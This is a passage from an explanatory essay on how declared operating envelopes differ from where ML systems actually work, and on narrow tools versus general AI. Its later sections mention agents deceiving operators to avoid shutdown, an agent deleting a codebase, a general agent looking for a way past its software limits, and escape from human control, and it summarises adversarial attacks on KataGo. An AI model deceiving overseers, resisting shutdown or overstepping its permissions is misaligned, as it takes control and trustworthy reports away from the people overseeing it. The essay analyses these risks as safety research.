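Instead of searching for readable properties that predict errors, a maker can build a model that has to use readable properties, like the bird classifiers that CB-SLICE examined. Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning*, describe such designs, known as concept bottleneck models. If g scores the concepts in a picture x, such as "stripes", and f derives the answer from those scores, the model's answer is

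ŷ = f(g(x)).

If each score is yes or no, all pictures with the same concepts get the same answer. With ten concepts, f has only 1,024 possible inputs, so a person could in principle check every one. An expert can also correct a concept while using the model, for instance when an X-ray is noisy but still readable, and the model then updates its answer.

The part that recognises the concepts is still an ordinary network with its own competence region, but a user can look at the picture and see whether there are stripes.

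The design fails if the scores carry information beyond the concepts they are named after, which researchers call leakage. For example, a pneumonia model that must score "shadow in the lung" could learn to output 0.91 for shadows in images from one hospital and 0.93 for those from another. A doctor would read both as "yes", but f could use the difference to identify the hospital. Training encourages leakage when the named concepts don't contain enough information to give the right answer, which is often the case.

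*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) tests for leakage by shuffling the concept labels among the training pictures and retraining the model. The shuffled labels contain no information about the pictures, so a model that relies only on the concepts should do no better than guessing, which gives 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Anything higher is leakage. The paper's own design showed no sign of leakage. A "label-free" design, which gets its concepts from a pretrained model instead of people, leaked strongly because its final layer could read the class from the exact scores.

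Some designs deliberately let extra information through, which makes them more accurate when the list of concepts is incomplete. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues found that this can make correcting the concepts less effective on unfamiliar inputs. They added slight random noise to pictures and then replaced every predicted concept with the correct one. A plain bottleneck model ended up as accurate as on clean pictures with the same corrections, but a model with an extra channel stayed clearly less accurate, because the channel still carried the effects of the noise and nobody could correct it.

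Their remedy weakens the extra channel when the model is unsure of a concept. If p is the predicted probability that the concept is present, the channel's strength is multiplied by

1 − H(p), where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

The channel is closed when the model gives a concept a probability of p = 0.5 and lets about 92% of its signal through at p = 0.99. The new design responded much better to corrections on both familiar and unfamiliar images, but the channel stays open when the model is confidently wrong about a concept.

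### Checking for the features an answer depends on

A maker can also leave the model unchanged and find out which internal features it uses. Valentin and colleagues did this for a network trained on the LARD 2.0 pictures to mark the four corners of a runway. The network divides each picture into 256 patches and describes each patch with 384 numbers. A separate program found 512 recurring patterns in these numbers. For most patches, adding up at most eight of the patterns reproduces the patch's numbers fairly well.

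The pictures come from four sources with different visual styles. The team counted a pattern as content if it appeared about equally often in all four, and as style otherwise. They set the cutoff so that half the patterns fell into each group. The content patterns they examined responded to things like runway edges and threshold markings, and the style patterns to things like ground texture and the quirks of a simulator.

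About 82% of the weight behind the network's output was on content patterns. When the same network was trained from scratch, the share was still 80%, but the median error was 3.2 pixels instead of 1.9. A network can therefore rely mostly on the right kind of feature and still place the corners badly. The sorting can also be wrong, because a pattern that depends on clear skies will count as content if all four sources show clear skies.

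The team's monitor needed only 34 of the 512 patterns, 78% of them content patterns, to decide whether a picture is in scope. It separated acceptable pictures from unacceptable ones with an AUC of 0.96. However, the unacceptable pictures were crops that left out all four corners of the runway, so no network could have marked the corners. The test shows that the monitor can detect when the runway is missing, but not whether it can detect when the network misplaces the corners of a visible runway, which are the errors that matter most inside a declared envelope.

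An aviation inspector could look at the picture patches that activate each of the 34 patterns and judge whether they make sense, which no one can do with a distance in feature space. A pilot would still see only "accepted" or "rejected". The team hasn't yet tested whether the patterns stay stable when the network is retrained, so an inspector might have to repeat the review after each update.

### Controlling the surroundings

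Operators can sometimes keep difficult cases away from a system. A factory can fix the camera and the lamps, a hospital can scan every patient with the same settings, and a mine can close its roads to the public. A factor that no longer varies can't make some cases in a cell succeed and others fail, even if nobody listed it.

In *Certified ML Object Detection for Surveillance Missions*, Belcaid, Bonnafous and colleagues (2024) describe a system that watches for drones around sensitive sites. A radar finds flying objects, and a network checks the camera images for drones. The declared envelope covers drones of 0.5 to 1 metre, from 6 am to 10 pm, in sunny to slightly cloudy weather. Distant aeroplanes and helicopters can also appear under these conditions and are hard to tell from drones. They suggest forbidding installation near airports, which can make such cases as rare as necessary.

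They don't measure the effect, but the formula for the error rate shows how it would work. Suppose one object in 50 near an airport is a distant aircraft, and the network mistakes half of them for drones. These mistakes add one percentage point to the error rate. At a remote site where only one object in 5,000 is an aircraft, the same network would add only 0.01 points this way, because it sees fewer aircraft.

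The site rule is easy to check on a map, but it rules out airports, which need drone detection. It also doesn't cover factors that other people control. For example, Belcaid and colleagues mention an intruder who paints a drone green to blend in with the grass. The training and test data therefore have to include such drones.

Controlling the conditions of use can also do harm if it starts after the model has been trained. When the invented hospital A switched to bedside X-rays for everyone, its procedure became more uniform, but its model did no better than guessing. If the maker had collected all the training images at the bedside, the type of machine could not have been linked to the diagnosis, and the model could not have learned that shortcut. The maker therefore needs to train and test the model under the controlled conditions in which customers will use it.

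### What each approach costs

| Approach | Use given up | Main cost | What a user can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-error rules | 56% of the oxides, 11% of the molecules | Test cases with known answers | Each limit, before running the model |
| Demand ratings | Depends on the chosen limit | Rating thousands of questions, and then each new one | The ratings and the descriptions of the levels |
| Named concepts | None, but accuracy may fall if concepts are missing | Labels for every concept, or a pretrained model to supply them | The concepts reported for each case |
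| Feature monitor | Not measured on pictures with a visible runway | Access to the network's internals and expert analysis | Only whether the monitor accepts the case |
| Controlled surroundings | Every site or patient that doesn't fit | Fixed equipment, strict procedures or a restricted choice of site | Whether the site and the procedure comply |

The low-error rules have the strongest evidence, because both studies measured the model's errors on data that was not used to choose the rules. Those studies also had an advantage that developers of image-reading models lack, because a computer can calculate hundreds of exact properties from the structure of a crystal or molecule, including ones that matter to the model. A photograph comes with only a few recorded facts, such as the time and the camera, and in the runway study the recorded flight position was almost no help in predicting where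 the detector failed.

For images, controlling the surroundings may be more practical if the operator has enough authority over them. A factory owner has that authority, but a carmaker doesn't have it over public roads. Named concepts suit tasks that experts already break down into visible signs, as radiologists often do, provided someone tests the model for leakage.

A maker can combine several of these approaches, but the order matters. If a hospital standardises its scans after the maker has found low-error rules or built a feature monitor, the rules or monitor will reflect the old mix of cases. It is safer to standardise the operating conditions first, then collect the data, and then search for the rules or build the monitor.

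## What a declared envelope can be trusted for

These methods can narrow the gap between a declared envelope and a competence region, but some failures will usually remain inside the envelope. For example, the invented model that did worst on rainy nights still makes 7 errors in 300 permitted cases after its maker excludes rainy nights. How much these failures matter depends on what people use the envelope for.

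### Four uses of an envelope

A mismatch between the declared envelope and the model's actual competence does the least harm when people use the envelope to assign responsibility. If records show that all 7 errors happened in permitted conditions, the user kept to the envelope and the maker has to explain the failures. Nobody needs to predict which cases will fail, but people must be able to check the conditions without looking at the outcome. A maker that requires "adequate image quality" without defining it can say after any failure that the image was inadequate.

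An envelope can also rule out conditions known to be bad. The maker only has to know that the model does much worse in them, and 13 errors on 100 rainy nights would be reason enough to exclude them. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car detected floodwater on a road with a 40 mph limit, slowed down and kept going. That same day, before it had a permanent fix, Waymo restricted driving when and where faster roads were more likely to flood, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which Waymo wrote for NHTSA, the US road safety regulator.

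Such exclusions cover only the failures someone has found. In April 2026, Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into planned freeway construction zones six times. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars handled closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes with active construction. Waymo restricted freeway driving again, then began to resume it on 25 June after a software update, as NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes.

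The third use is to identify the population a test result applies to. The invented model's 2.3% error rate, for example, covers only the permitted cases. But a list of conditions doesn't show how often each one occurs. Pai's target for the taxiing aircraft, 2 failures in 10,000 flights, assumes that an average flight passes two "No Entry" signs. If an airline's flights averaged eight, the same detector would have four times as many chances to fail under the same declared conditions.

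Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems*, propose checking these frequencies one parameter at a time. If P(x) is the share of value x in the intended use and Q(x) is its share in the test data, they calculate

D = Σ P(x) · log(P(x) / Q(x)).

D is 0 for a perfect match. Under the suggested thresholds, a value below 0.05 is excellent and a value of 0.5 or more is a failure. If half of all use is at night but only a fifth of the test cases are, D is 0.22, which would count as moderate.

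Test data can score perfectly on every parameter and still give the wrong error rate. Suppose half of all cases are at night and half are in rain, and the test data match both shares. Before the exclusion, the invented model's error rate is 6.6% if rainy nights make up 45% of cases, but 3.4% if they make up 5%. All four combinations of time and weather occur either way, so checking that each is present wouldn't reveal the difference. Stefani and colleagues leave combinations to a separate check.

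A passenger or patient usually wants to know that their own case is safe, and this is where a mismatch does the most harm. The invented model's envelope can't show which 7 of the 300 permitted cases will fail. The average error rate does limit how common bad groups can be. With 7 errors, groups in which the model is wrong at least half the time can contain at most 14 of the 300 cases. But a patient can't tell whether they are in one of those groups. Someone may reasonably accept a system with a very low average error rate, but their confidence then comes from the test results, and the envelope only shows which results apply.

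### Whether people look for failures in the wrong places

Ryan and McDermid argue in *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?* (2024) that engineers rely too heavily on envelopes, even during design and testing. They accept envelopes for conventional machines, for much the same reasons that a motor's rating works and because the operator understands the conditions much as the designers do. But they argue that this reasoning fails for learned components, because their performance is highly uncertain even in the domain they were designed for. The runway detector, with its 20% error rate inside the landing cone, is an example.

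Their next premise is that envelopes reflect human ideas of difficulty, such as fog and rain, whereas a network processes arrays of numbers and may have trouble with other things. They show a picture of street art on a building that a YOLOv5 detector labelled as a bus. The runway detector's trouble with pixel noise also supports this. In the materials study, however, the groups that chemists named mostly matched the structure of the data, so how much the human view differs from the model's probably depends on the field.

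Ryan and McDermid then argue that the envelope determines which data makers collect and which tests they run, so makers look for failures mainly where people expect them, and good results give false confidence. In their view, tighter wording, more unusual test cases and more data would at best "plug a few more holes". This is plausible, but they don't measure the effect. Their most serious example is the fatal 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, in which an automated car kept changing its classification of a pedestrian pushing a bicycle. The system failed on something a person would recognise, but the crash doesn't show that testers had neglected such cases because of an envelope.

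Ryan and McDermid conclude that makers should put more effort into examining the trained model to find its actual domain. Makers could then deal with the gaps by changing the wider system, and retrain only if a gap is serious and there is no better remedy. Ryan and McDermid say they are unsure how feasible this is. Someone would have to translate the model's internal representation into terms that a safety analysis can use, and retraining could change the domain again.

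The evidence on feasibility is mixed. Domino found only 36% of the known failing groups in its tests, while the rule for the MBTR materials model removed most of the large errors by excluding more than half of the materials. A translated description would also consist of cells, so it could still contain failures even if it were a better envelope.

### Why makers still start with conditions people can describe

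Engineers have to decide which data to collect before they have a model to test. In scenario-driven development, an approach described in the National Academies report, they divide the operating domain into scenarios, such as turning right across a pedestrian crossing or merging onto an expressway. They set an accuracy target for each scenario, stricter where mistakes would do more harm, and use early training runs to estimate how much data they need. A separate team collects its own test data and measures the error rate in every scenario, so poor performance in a rare scenario is less likely to be missed because the average is good.

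The report also recommends having several teams write the requirements independently and treating agreement between them as a sign that the requirements are valid. This could catch one team's oversight, but it wouldn't answer Ryan and McDermid's objection, because all the teams may share the same human ideas of what is difficult.

Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues at the car supplier Bosch offer a better reply in *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2024). They accept that listing every relevant property of the world is "practically impossible". They use the envelope to plan where and when to record data, preferably on real roads instead of a test track, so that the recordings also include details nobody specified. The training data can then include camera noise even if the envelope doesn't list it. This helps only if the unlisted factors vary in the recordings much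 as they will in use, and the recordings can still contain shortcuts.

Regulators need a declared domain too. Europe's aviation regulator requires data that are complete and representative, and nobody can assess either property without knowing what the data should represent. Stefani and colleagues note that the guidance doesn't specify how to measure these properties. An operator can check rules about place and time against a map and a clock before a trip, and a court can check them against the records afterwards. Dario and colleagues add that engineers can verify and certify monitors based on such rules.

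Ryan and McDermid would keep the human-written domain as the starting point for design, so the disagreement is mostly about what to do once a model exists. A maker that has tested its listed scenarios may well learn more by searching for unlisted failures than by dividing the scenarios further. Neither side has compared the two approaches on one system with the same budget.

### Stopped school buses

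In autumn 2025, Waymo cars began passing school buses that had stopped with their red lights flashing and their stop arms out. The cars already had a feature to keep them from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a software release dated 20 August changed how the cars predicted the behaviour of other road users. Because of the new predictions, the software sometimes classified a Waymo car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car drove on.

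Waymo deployed the release widely in mid-September and found the first known case through field monitoring on 22 September. Engineers investigating a rise in such events worked out the cause in October. Waymo updated all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November and decided in December to issue a recall. It knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions.

An envelope that lists places, hours, speeds and weather, as California's public entries do, would not have excluded these encounters. The missing attribute was whether the software judged the car to be blocking a priority vehicle. Waymo identified it only after the failures, and a passenger could not have checked it. Earlier software had not shown this behaviour, so the competence region had changed even though the streets and buses had not.

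Adding that attribute would not have covered a later failure. On 12 January 2026, in daylight and clear weather on a dry road, an empty Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus. The car asked a remote assistant whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, according to the US accident investigator NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

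In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the recall had fixed the problem. Most of the incidents had happened after Waymo said the update was complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The cars may have met more school buses by then, so the number of incidents alone doesn't show that the software got worse.

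It was fairly clear that Waymo had to answer for the failures. It owned the cars and controlled their software, and NHTSA sent it *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025). Ruling out encounters with stopped school buses was much harder than ruling out floods, because a car could meet a stopped bus on many ordinary streets on a school day.

Researchers also discovered a missing attribute in the field when Google tested a system that checks retinal photographs for diabetic eye disease. They visited 11 clinics in Thailand over eight months. *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* (Beede, 2020) reports that lighting differed between clinics and affected image quality. The system could reject blurred or dark images as ungradable, and the original protocol automatically referred those patients to an eye specialist. The team changed the protocol so that specialists reviewed the images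 and medical records first, which spared some patients an unnecessary trip. Because the system rejected these images instead of grading them, the main problem was reduced availability.

*Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, a study of 7,651 patients in Thailand's national screening programme, found an accuracy of 94.7% for sight-threatening disease. The system could reach that average and still refuse many images at a badly lit clinic. Besides lighting, the envelope may need to specify the photographer's training. The medical news site MDedge reports a comparison in which 42.5% of retinal photographs were ungradable in primary care, where medical assistants took them, compared with 14.5% in specialty clinics, which used a trained eye photographer.

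### What a better declaration would include

A maker can't list every missing attribute in advance, but it can publish what it knows about failures inside the envelope. For the runway detector, a fuller declaration might look like this:

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Model version | YOLOv5-n, further trained on 6,410 generated pictures of 22 runways, with an identifier for the exact weights |
| Conditions | The six flight limits, standard markings, one fully visible runway, clear daylight |
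| Error rates, requiring 70% overlap | 20% inside the flight limits, 22% outside, 29% in the thickest artificial fog, 82% with the strongest pixel noise |
| Not tested | Real camera images, night, real bad weather, fog and noise together |
| Monitor | The competence monitor rejects about 11% of pictures, and 18% of the accepted ones are still errors |
| Field results | None |

The error rates are too high for this to be a usable landing aid, even allowing for the strict overlap rule. Someone who read only the conditions might think it was one.

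Each error rate should come with the number of cases behind it. Christensen and colleagues' method for building an envelope from records can help, because it counts how many original records each retained record represents. The counts don't affect the boundary, but a maker could publish them to show which parts of the envelope rest on little data. With many attributes, the list of untested combinations would be too long to print, so the maker could instead state what share of the combinations it has tested and name the untested ones that users are most likely to meet.

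The school bus recall shows why the declaration needs to name the model version. If the maker doesn't repeat every test for each release, it should state which results come from an older version.

Some entries in a declared envelope can't be completed until the system is in use. The National Academies report finds that nobody can check before deployment whether the examples used to build a novelty detector represent the novelties it will encounter. Abrecht and colleagues recommend monitoring systems in the field and adding newly discovered conditions to the specification. Interpreting field results also requires a measure of exposure. Waymo's recall report gives the number of citations but not the number of stopped school buses its cars encountered, and 12 citations in 1,000 encounters would be a much worse record than 12 in 100,000.

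## Whether unknown competence weakens the case for narrow tools over general AI

Some researchers argue that developers should mostly build systems that do one job, such as reading scans, detecting runways or driving a car, instead of general agents that plan and act across almost any task. They argue this partly because people can keep a narrow system within limits. That argument may be weaker than it looks if even the maker can't say exactly where such a system works.

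### The case for narrow tools

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) describes Comprehensive AI Services, an alternative to a single general agent. It is a large collection of systems that each provide a service, such as translation, route planning, or the development of new services. Together, these systems could do whatever people want from a general agent, since no single task requires every ability.

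In Drexler's view, developers can control what information a system receives, how large it is, what it keeps after each task and what they train it to do, even if nobody understands how it works internally. The edges of its abilities may be "fuzzy", but he expects it to lack abilities far from its task. A vision system won't prove theorems, for example, because developers trying to save money will leave out abilities it doesn't need.

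In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) say a dangerous agent needs three things: actions it can take, goals (a preference for some outcomes over others), and intelligence, meaning knowledge and the ability to reason with it. They claim that removing any one would prevent most ways of losing control. A narrow tool lacks intelligence outside its field. Their own proposal, Scientist AI, would know a great deal but have no goals, and would only output the probabilities of answers to questions. They think narrow agents, such as self-driving systems, might also be safe if their abilities are limited enough, though several of them could collude.

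Aguirre (2023), in *Keep the Future Human*, an essay revised in 2025, considers AI most dangerous when it combines high autonomy, generality and intelligence. The chapter *Engineering the future* describes AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, as "narrow and very controllable". Aguirre argues that autonomous tools should come with a guarantee that limits what they can do, stated as a probability with a reason to believe it. The physicist Max Tegmark made a similar case in a 2024 talk, calling artificial general intelligence "unnecessary, undesirable and preventable", according to Nextgov's *‘Team Human’ vs. AI* (2024).

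Another argument for narrow tools is practical and doesn't depend on the risk of losing control of AI. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), which draws on policing, recommends a narrow tool wherever one is viable, because its bounded tasks, defined data and measurable outputs make it feasible to check. The paper accepts that in many cases no narrow tool will be viable, for instance because the training data don't exist.

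### What people need to know to bound a tool

The objection from unknown competence has three premises:

1. Narrow tools are safer than general AI because people can bound them.
2. To bound a tool, people must know where it works.
3. Nobody knows exactly where a learned tool works.

If all three claims are true, narrow tools lose their advantage. The claim that nobody knows where a learned tool works is mostly right about individual cases. A maker can measure the tool's average error rate, and can sometimes learn more, as with models of smooth physical laws, but usually can't say which permitted cases will fail.

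People can limit what a tool does without knowing when it is right, so the claim that bounding a tool requires this knowledge is much weaker. Suppose an online shop uses a model to approve refunds. Ordinary software around the model blocks any refund above $50 and any refund that would take the day's total above $1,000. The shop can't lose more than $1,000 a day through refunds, whichever requests the model misjudges.

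*Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) proposes fixed rules of this general kind for agents that work in a single domain. It classes programs such as Claude Code as general-purpose because they can edit files, run commands and use the internet. A rule can cover everything a refund agent might do, because it can take only a few actions, but nobody could list everything an agent with a command line might do.

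*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) argues that nobody can decide, certify or enforce the safety of such agents after the fact, though for finite systems it finds the problem intractable rather than impossible. Earlier work reached related conclusions from Rice's theorem, which implies that no single method can determine, for every possible program, whether its behaviour has a given property. These results are about programs in general, and an engineer can still choose a program simple enough to check, like the $1,000 cap.

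The same paper argues that a system made entirely of safe agents can behave unsafely. For example, one tool might be able to read customers' records but not send anything, while another can send messages but not see the records. If someone connects them, the records can leak. A collection of narrow services therefore needs limits on the connections between services as well as on each service. Drexler acknowledges that agent-like behaviour could arise from interactions between services, and that there is "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe general agents.

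### Errors in a task and aims across tasks

When a program that marks nodules on lung scans misses one, the harm comes from an error in its own task. Bengio and colleagues worry mainly about systems that pursue aims across many tasks, for example by deceiving their operators to avoid being shut down. We can show that the lung program can't do this without knowing which nodules it misses, because it can only draw boxes on scans and its training gave it no knowledge of operators or of being shut down.

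This reasoning is weaker for a "narrow" product built on a general language model, because a model told to discuss only refunds can still write code. Drexler accepts that some services, such as translation, need broad knowledge of the world, and argues that a strong focus on the task can still keep them safe. But the developer can no longer argue that the product is safe because the model lacks other abilities, so safety depends much more on the product's permissions.

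Restricting an agent's permissions can also limit the damage from some ordinary errors. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites an AI agent that deleted a software company's entire codebase in July 2025. An agent with no hidden aims can do this by mistake if it has permission to delete files. Without that permission, the same mistake would have done much less damage.

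Limiting a tool's actions helps much less when the actions it needs to do its job are dangerous. A driverless car has to be able to keep going, and that was the harmful action when a Waymo car passed the school bus in Austin. The lung program's boxes can't hurt anyone directly, but a missing box can delay a diagnosis. Not knowing exactly where a tool works matters a great deal for harms like these.

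### Go programs that lose to a weak player

KataGo is a Go program that plays far better than any human. Its envelope is very clear because the rules specify the board and every legal move. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, looked for positions it handles badly. They trained an opponent, called an adversary, in games against a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary could query KataGo's network about any position but had no access to its weights. Training the adversary took less than 14% of the computing used to train KataGo.

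The team's first adversary got KataGo to end the game too early, so they patched that weakness and trained another. The new adversary gets KataGo to form a ring of stones, then captures the whole ring before KataGo protects it. It won all 1,048 games against the patched version playing without search, which means choosing moves without looking ahead. When KataGo examined about 4,096 positions per move, enough to beat the best human players, the adversary still won 95.7% of games. It won 72% against the unpatched version examining ten million positions per move.

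The adversary loses to human amateurs, but human experts can learn its strategy and use it to beat KataGo. Unlike adversarial examples in images, which alter the input artificially, the attack uses only legal moves.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences by training fresh attackers against each. The first came from KataGo's developer, who had added ring positions to its training games, which stopped the original attack. For the second, the researchers ran nine rounds in which an attacker and KataGo took turns training against each other. For the third, they built a new Go program around a different type of network, a vision transformer.

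| Defence | Attack | Positions examined per move | Games the attacker won |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Original ring attack | 4,096 | 97% |
| Ring positions in training, 2023 network | New attack without a ring | 512 | 91% |
| Ring positions in training, 2023 network | New ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| Ring positions in training, 2024 network | New ring attack | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training | Attacker from the last round | 65,536 | 42% |
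| Nine rounds of training | Separately trained ring attack | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of training | Separately trained ring attack | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Adapted ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences did help, and after the nine rounds the separately trained attack almost stopped working once KataGo searched more deeply. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack takes little compute, but that a new attacker can usually find a variation that works. A person would see only subtle differences between these rings and could easily defend against all of them.

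KataGo had a large weakness within its permitted positions, even though its envelope was exact and its average play was superhuman. But the program can only place a stone or pass, so the weakness can only make it lose games. Aguirre, who writes in the same essay that narrow systems may have exploitable weaknesses, could therefore be right to call AlphaGo controllable even if it has the same kind of flaw. Such a flaw would matter much more in a program that screens cargo or blocks fraud, where someone has a reason to search for it.

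### Cyclones missing from the training data

A weather model takes no action, but people can die if they rely on a wrong forecast. *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025) tests whether one such model, FourCastNet, can forecast storms stronger than any in its training data. FourCastNet predicts the state of the atmosphere six hours ahead and repeats this step to forecast further ahead.

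The lower the air pressure at a cyclone's centre, the stronger the storm. The team removed every training record with a pressure below 988 hectopascals (hPa) in the tropics. This removed roughly all cyclones of Categories 3 to 5 and a quarter of the data. For comparison, they also used the full training set and a set that kept all the strong storms but lost the same number of records at random. A fourth set lacked strong storms only in the Western Pacific, and a fifth only in the North Atlantic. They trained five models on each of the five sets and tested them on 20 Category 5 storms, whose pressure fell below 970 hPa.

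The models trained on strong storms forecast the falling pressure fairly well, although they somewhat underestimated the storms' intensity. The forecasts from models trained without strong storms barely went below 980 hPa. When a forecast began with a storm already stronger than any tropical storm in their training data, these models predicted that it would weaken. Someone relying on them would have prepared for a Category 3 storm instead of a Category 5, and nothing in the forecast indicated that it was wrong.

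Ordinary tests would not have revealed the problem, because the models trained without strong storms forecast global weather, weaker cyclones and the paths of strong cyclones about as well as the others did.

Models whose training data lacked strong storms from just one ocean basin did much better in that basin. They forecast that every tested storm there would strengthen, and for many they predicted pressures well below 970 hPa. In the Western Pacific, they matched the models trained on all the data for 3 of the 13 storms. Every training set also included storms outside the tropics with pressures that low, but those storms develop differently and didn't help. So neither region nor pressure alone would have been a good condition for an envelope. Performance depended on whether the model had learned from storms of similar strength that develop in the same way.

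A follow-up by some of the same researchers, *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* (2026), studied the rain that flooded Dubai in April 2024. The area around the city received 60 mm in 12 hours, while the maximum there in the training data was 33 mm. Five days ahead, two AI models, GraphCast and AIFS, forecast more than 50 mm. Another, FuXi, got the timing right but greatly underestimated the rain. Similar storms with at least as much rain had occurred elsewhere, and the study found evidence that the models learned from those but not from weaker ones.

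Newer systems have improved on cyclones. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) compared three AI models with a leading physics-based system. For about 90% of 41 storms in 2025, the AI model FGN gave a higher probability to the storm's actual positions than the physics-based system did, but it still underestimated peak winds. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* describes WeatherNext Cyclones, which was also trained on a dedicated cyclone database and predicts intensity better than a specialised regional model. Forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center already use it. Developers can evidently fix a narrow tool's weakness once they know about it and have suitable data, but these comparisons don't show how the models would handle a cyclone stronger than any on record.

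### General models have uneven competence too

It is no easier to determine where a general model is competent. In the 2026 puzzle tests described earlier, every model did worse on recent puzzles than on old ones, but some declined far more than others. General agents also carry out long tasks, in which errors accumulate. *AI Agent Systems* (2026) calls this accumulation the main way they fail. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time, and can't recover from a mistake, will complete only 37% of tasks with 100 steps.

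The makers of general models rarely specify which questions people may ask, so users decide when to rely on a model. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected 19,000 examples of how people make this judgement across 79 tasks. People saw what a model got right or wrong and inferred where else it would succeed. When mistakes had serious consequences, more capable models such as GPT-4 could do worse than weaker ones on the questions people chose to give them.

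An invented example shows how this can happen. An old model gets 10% of easy questions wrong and does so badly on hard ones that nobody uses it for them, so its error rate in use is 10%. A new model gets only 2% of easy questions and 40% of hard ones wrong. Its answers to easy questions impress people, so they start asking it equal numbers of both, and its error rate in use is 21%. The new model is better at both kinds of question, but people now encounter errors about twice as often. GPT-4 is an old model, and people may have become better at judging its successors. Even so, the maker of a general model still can't choose a representative test set without predicting what users will ask.

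General models also have advantages. Their training data cover far more than any one task, and the storm studies show, within one field, that examples from elsewhere can make up for missing local ones. The 2026 brain-scan study described earlier compares general and specialized models more directly. When researchers reversed the order of the slices, the general model GPT-5.4 changed its answer much less often than MedGemma-27B, which was adapted for medicine. However, a stable answer can still be wrong, and the models differ in more than the breadth of their training.

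A general model can also sometimes recognise that a case is unusual and explain why in words, which a nodule detector can't do. The models in the brain-scan study, for instance, could answer "unsure". That option is only useful if they choose it for the right cases, and the study's results on slice order don't measure that. General models' competence is also partly predictable, since ratings of what a question demands helped to predict which questions 15 language models would get right.

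### Comparing the two for one task

A defender of general AI can argue that a system's actions can be limited without training it narrowly. A hospital could put a general model behind software that accepts only scans and returns only bounding boxes. The model would have the same permissions as a narrow program, and its broader training might help it with cases the narrow program's developers never thought of. If it does, uncertainty about where narrow tools work is a reason to prefer the general model.

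A defender of narrow tools can reply that these limits are less secure around a more capable system. A nodule detector can't look for a way past its software, whereas a general agent might. Bengio and colleagues say that an AI guarding another AI must be at least as capable as the one it guards. People will also want to give a general model more tools because they make it more useful. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) considers the objection that a system without goals would lose out to competitors that actively gather information. The paper would let a predictor use tools only to improve its answer to the current question, and never in a way that trains it to steer the world.

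For a given task, the hospital could compare the expected harm from each system:

H = N · Σ P(x) · e(x) · h(x) + R.

N is the number of cases. As before, P(x) is the share of use that case x makes up, and e(x) is the chance of an error on it. The harm that error does after any human checks is h(x), and R is the expected harm from everything the system might do outside the task.

Suppose a hospital reads 10,000 scans a year, the narrow program gets 3% wrong and the general model 2%, and each error does one unit of harm. The narrow program then does 300 units of harm a year and the general model 200. If both can only return boxes on the scans, they can do almost no other harm, so the general model is better. But if the general model can also use the hospital's email and records, and this access has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing 150,000 units of harm, it adds 150 units a year on average.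 The general model's expected harm is then 350 units, so the narrow program is better.

The hospital can estimate the harm from errors by running both systems on the same representative patients and following up the results. It should weight each error by the harm it does, because a simple count can mislead. FGN, for example, locates cyclones better than the physics-based system but underestimates their peak winds, so the better choice for planning an evacuation may depend on whether the storm's path or its strength matters more to the plan. The hospital also has to count the cases each system leaves unanswered, since someone else must handle them.

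R is much harder to estimate. A test on 10,000 scans provides almost no information about a 1 in 1,000 chance per year, and there is no record from which to calculate how often a highly capable agent would escape human control. Bengio and colleagues therefore apply the precautionary principle, which calls for caution when a possible harm is extreme and its likelihood unknown. Someone who agrees might choose the narrow program even if it misses more nodules, while someone who trusts the limits around the general model would choose whichever system does less harm through its errors. Better knowledge of where the nodule program works would improve the estimate of those errors but hardly change R.
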